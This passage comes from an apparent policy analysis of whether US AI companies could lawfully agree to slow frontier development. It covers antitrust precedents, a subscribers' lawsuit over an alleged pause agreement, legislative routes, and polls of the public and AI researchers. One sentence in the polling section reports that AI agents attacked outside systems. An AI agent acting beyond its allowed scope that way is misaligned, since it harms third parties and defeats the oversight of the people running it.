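The car makers' delay made the public less safe, whereas the AI companies want a delay to make the public safer. But US courts have been unwilling to accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. An engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the lowest bidders would design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Under the rule of reason, companies can defend an agreement by arguing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition is harmful.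 The Court said that argument should be made to Congress.

Supporters of a slowdown make a similar argument when they say that racing leads companies to neglect safety. The companies would have a better defence if they agreed on something other than speed. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. Rivals can share a test for dangerous behaviour and still compete to release the best model, so a court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to such an agreement.

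The terms that make a pause work could also make it easier to condemn under antitrust law. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A court might see a pause with those terms as a detailed agreement between competitors about when to bring their products to market. A vague promise to be careful would be legally safer but very hard to enforce.

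### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

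The plaintiffs say that the agreement took shape mainly in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei. They also point to the July petition, in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They accept that each company may slow down on its own, ask Congress for rules or request an exemption, but they object to rivals deciding together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

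The case depends first on whether there was an agreement. Companies do not break the law just by behaving alike, and saying "I agree" on social media is different from accepting a limit. But an agreement need not be secret or written down. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same proposal, knew the others had received it, and went along with it. Evidence that the AI companies later settled on a speed would help the subscribers. The three proposals Altman described in October suggest that the companies were discussing a speed but had not chosen one.

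The companies could also rely on their right to petition the government. Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, and the July petition was addressed to the government. In part of his essay, Amodei also asked officials to mediate or at least enable talks, and to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation was more useful to the subscribers' case, though he may only have meant that each company could start improving its own safety.

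The subscribers would have difficulty proving that they lost anything. The companies had released strong new models in the three weeks before the suit. A court would have to estimate how good later models would have been without the alleged agreement, and separate the agreement's effect from that of pauses that followed security failures.

Damages could still be large, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If slower progress reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Fear of such awards could discourage useful safety cooperation long before any court decided whether it was legal.

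The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the lawsuit. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

### Lawful ways to slow down

| Route | Antitrust risk | Would it slow every leading US company? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Very low | No | Rivals can carry on |
| Companies share safety research and tests | Lower than for an agreed pause | No | It sets no limit on speed |
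| Congress imposes a common limit | Very low for companies that obey | Yes | A presidential veto |
| Congress exempts an agreement from antitrust law | Low within the terms of the exemption | Only those that join | Distrust of the companies |

Unilateral action is the simplest option, and Anthropic has shown that a company can take it quickly. A company should be careful about promising to slow down if a named rival does the same, because that begins to look like an offer to the rival. The company would be safer publishing its own rule, letting evaluators confirm that it is following the rule, and asking the government to impose the rule on everyone.

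Lawfare suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance promising to apply the rule of reason to joint safety research done in good faith. This would not need a new law, but it would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

The White House accord would not necessarily protect the AI companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse an agreement to support prices by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Giving evaluators access should be legally safe for the AI companies, since it doesn't restrict what they sell. But they would need clearer authority from Congress, beyond the accord, to agree on when to release their models.

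A statutory exemption could provide that authority, but it would face strong opposition. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. His concern is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss training speed could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. A narrow exemption could require a government official to attend meetings, forbid discussion of prices and customers, require the agreement to be public, and expire after a year or two. It still could not force an unwilling company to join.

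The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but the purpose was to get more equipment to hospitals. A president who used the law to hold back AI would probably face a court challenge.

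Hanley and Rao would instead structure safety talks so that the companies need no exemption. These talks are easiest to defend when they cover incidents, test methods and security weaknesses. An independent body could collect this information and pass on what other companies need to protect themselves, without revealing anyone's release plans. This would help with safety but leave most of the pressure to race in place.

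A direct legal limit is the most dependable way to slow every American company, because each could obey the government without making an agreement with its rivals. But the government could impose a limit arbitrarily. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, then let them return 19 days later. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but under a defined administrative process that would prevent secretive decisions.

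## What the public, experts and AI workers say they want

A legal limit on AI would need political support, and most Americans say AI is developing too fast. It is less clear how much slower they want it to go or what they would give up to slow it.

### A pause or just a slower pace

In February, roughly two-thirds of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). A late-September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026). The share who thought so hardly changed between the two polls, although in those months Amodei called for a slowdown and the public learned that AI agents had attacked outside systems.

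Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* both found clear majorities in favour of a pause in 2025. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. Verasight's question mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause but not that others opposed one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead let people choose among four speeds.

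| Poll of US adults | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | National | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
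| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | National | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

When people could choose a milder option, fewer than a third wanted to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Many people may not distinguish sharply between slowing AI and stopping it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both.

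The polls from February and September are also harder to compare than they look, because many people told Pew they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too fast in February and 65% did in September. Opinion may have softened, or people with no firm view may have given an answer in the September poll.

Polls can measure how much people fear AI, but not how dangerous AI is. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A slowdown designed mainly to prevent a loss of control would therefore not address misuse, the greater worry for most respondents.

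### China, jobs, medicine and prices

Most American voters still prefer caution when a question mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But it is easy to support a "careful" approach, and someone could want one without wanting slower development.

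Other answers also suggest that competition with China is not most people's main concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. In the same survey, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was.

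An international agreement might divide voters more than a domestic slowdown would. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, 51% said yes and 49% preferred that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

Republican answers also depend on how concrete the choice is. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. But when a CNBC poll offered a choice between a pause and continued development while Congress works on regulations, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement chose continued development by about 55% to 27%, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The two results don't directly conflict, because MAGA supporters are only some of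 the Republican electorate, but they show that support for safety doesn't reliably predict support for a pause.

Fear for jobs probably makes a slowdown more popular. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, Balara (2026) found that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. These polls show that people expect workers to lose from AI, but not whether slowing the training of new models would help those workers.

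The prospect of medical benefits could reduce support for slowing AI. CBS found that Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of hope and worry. But none of the questions in the table tied slower AI to a later cure, a higher price or a worse product. Quinnipiac came closest, finding that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see that as a drawback.

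Pollsters could measure how these drawbacks affect support by asking a random half of a sample about a one-year pause and the other half about a one-year pause that also delayed new cancer treatments by a year. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. If a poll with that margin were split in half, the margin on the difference between the halves would be about 5.8 points, so it could detect a large fall in support but not a small one. Other versions could mention China, prices or jobs.

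Comparing separate polls is a poor way to measure the effect of question wording, because their samples and dates also differ. When pollsters asked about the 2023 open letter, for example, support for a pause ranged from 51% to 61%. The lowest figure came from a survey that briefly gave the views of technology leaders who opposed the pause, but support was 60% on another question that mentioned opposition.

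### Other countries and income groups

Americans are unusually worried about AI, so their answers don't represent the world's. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. People who worry about AI don't necessarily want a slowdown, but a government whose citizens are mostly excited would have less reason to join an international one.

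Pollsters publicise differences by political party much more often than differences by income. This gap matters because poorer people could lose more from automation and also gain more from cheap medical or legal advice. A low-paid worker might want AI kept out of her workplace but welcome a better chatbot at home. Pollsters could not distinguish those views with a single question about the speed of AI.

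### AI researchers, economists and company staff

AI researchers were far more divided than the public the last time a large survey asked them about the speed of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, who had earlier argued for considering a slowdown. She and her colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

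| Preferred speed of AI progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower. But only about 15% of those contacted took part, and the rest may have had different views. The answers are also three years old. A researcher who was happy with the speed of progress in 2023 might want a slowdown now that at least one leading company has doubled its pace.

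Surveys of economists tend to ask how AI will affect growth and employment, not how fast it should advance. An economist who expects AI to raise growth might still want it to spread slowly enough for displaced workers to find new jobs. Economic models of gradual automation don't show what most economists prefer either, since only a few interested people write them.

No AI company appears to have published a representative survey of what its staff think about slowing down. The 1,324 signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition don't show what AI workers as a whole think. If 20,000 employees could have signed, for example, the signers would be under 7% of them, and the rest might have disagreed, feared for their careers, or never seen the petition. Employees also couldn't use the petition to say they wanted faster progress, and it asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

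A useful staff survey would need an outside organisation to invite a random sample from each company and guarantee anonymity. It should let respondents choose among several speeds of AI progress. It should also ask separately about slowing alone and slowing together with rivals, because an employee could sensibly oppose a pause at her own company but support one that bound the whole industry. The results should be reported separately for safety researchers and sales staff, and for employees with and without large shareholdings.

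### Forty votes against data centres

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that 40 went against the industry; the exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Unlike answers to a pollster, these votes had consequences, since a town that turns away a data centre may lose tax revenue and construction work. But its residents can still use AI that runs on chips elsewhere, so they were not voting to give up better models or cheaper services.

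The near-unanimous result also overstates national agreement, because measures reach the ballot mainly where someone has organised a campaign. Still, opposition is broad across the whole electorate. In the CNBC poll, 63% did not want an AI data centre nearby and only 13% supported one.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself and were not only objecting to electricity bills and server farms. Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium.

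The reasons people give for opposing data centres only partly support him. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac survey in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Prominent reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes another poll, in which 18% named water use, 18% energy consumption and 14% the wider environment. A further 14% said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself. Hostility to AI therefore matters, but it does not seem to be most people's main reason.

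People can also dislike data centres and want AI development to continue. MAGA supporters preferred continued development to a pause by two to one, yet 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 40% would oppose it. They object to the location, and a resident of a town that voted against a data centre could easily feel the same way.

Krueger's better evidence comes from polls on AI itself. He writes that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He also says that a pause is popular with people "of all political stripes", which goes too far given the MAGA supporters' answers. One poll he cites for this is a Politico survey. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) shows that the survey's headline finding was about the danger people see in AI, which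 they can see without supporting a pause.

The pause Krueger proposes would do little for voters worried about bills and water. He and 26 other researchers suggest a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Data centres running those chips would still use electricity and water. Krueger also says a moratorium on new data centres would not be enough to stop AI. The two policies overlap less than he implies in his reading of the election.

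### How much voters care

Krueger also points to two races for governor. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium on data centre construction and defeated Greg Abbott. In New Hampshire, the Republican Kelly Ayotte called for a moratorium and won re-election. Hinojosa ran in a very good year for Democrats, so she might have won without the issue. Ayotte's win against that national trend is more interesting, but governors win re-election for many reasons.

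Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. Support for a slowdown could still be widespread, because people often agree with a policy without choosing a candidate based on it.

A September poll shows how wide that gap can be. Half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for his clashes with the AI industry, commissioned the poll. The organisation had no obvious reason to want AI ranked last, so the low ranking is more believable than a finding that suited its cause.

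AI could matter more to voters than that ranking suggests, since someone who fears losing her job to AI might name the economy as her main concern. Even so, opponents of a slowdown have an advantage in Congress when voters give the issue low priority. Companies that could lose billions will lobby over the details of a bill, and many of its supporters may not notice when those details change.

Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gives voters a reason to prefer legal limits to voluntary promises. But distrust of the political parties makes it harder to turn public support into law. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI, more than trusted either one.
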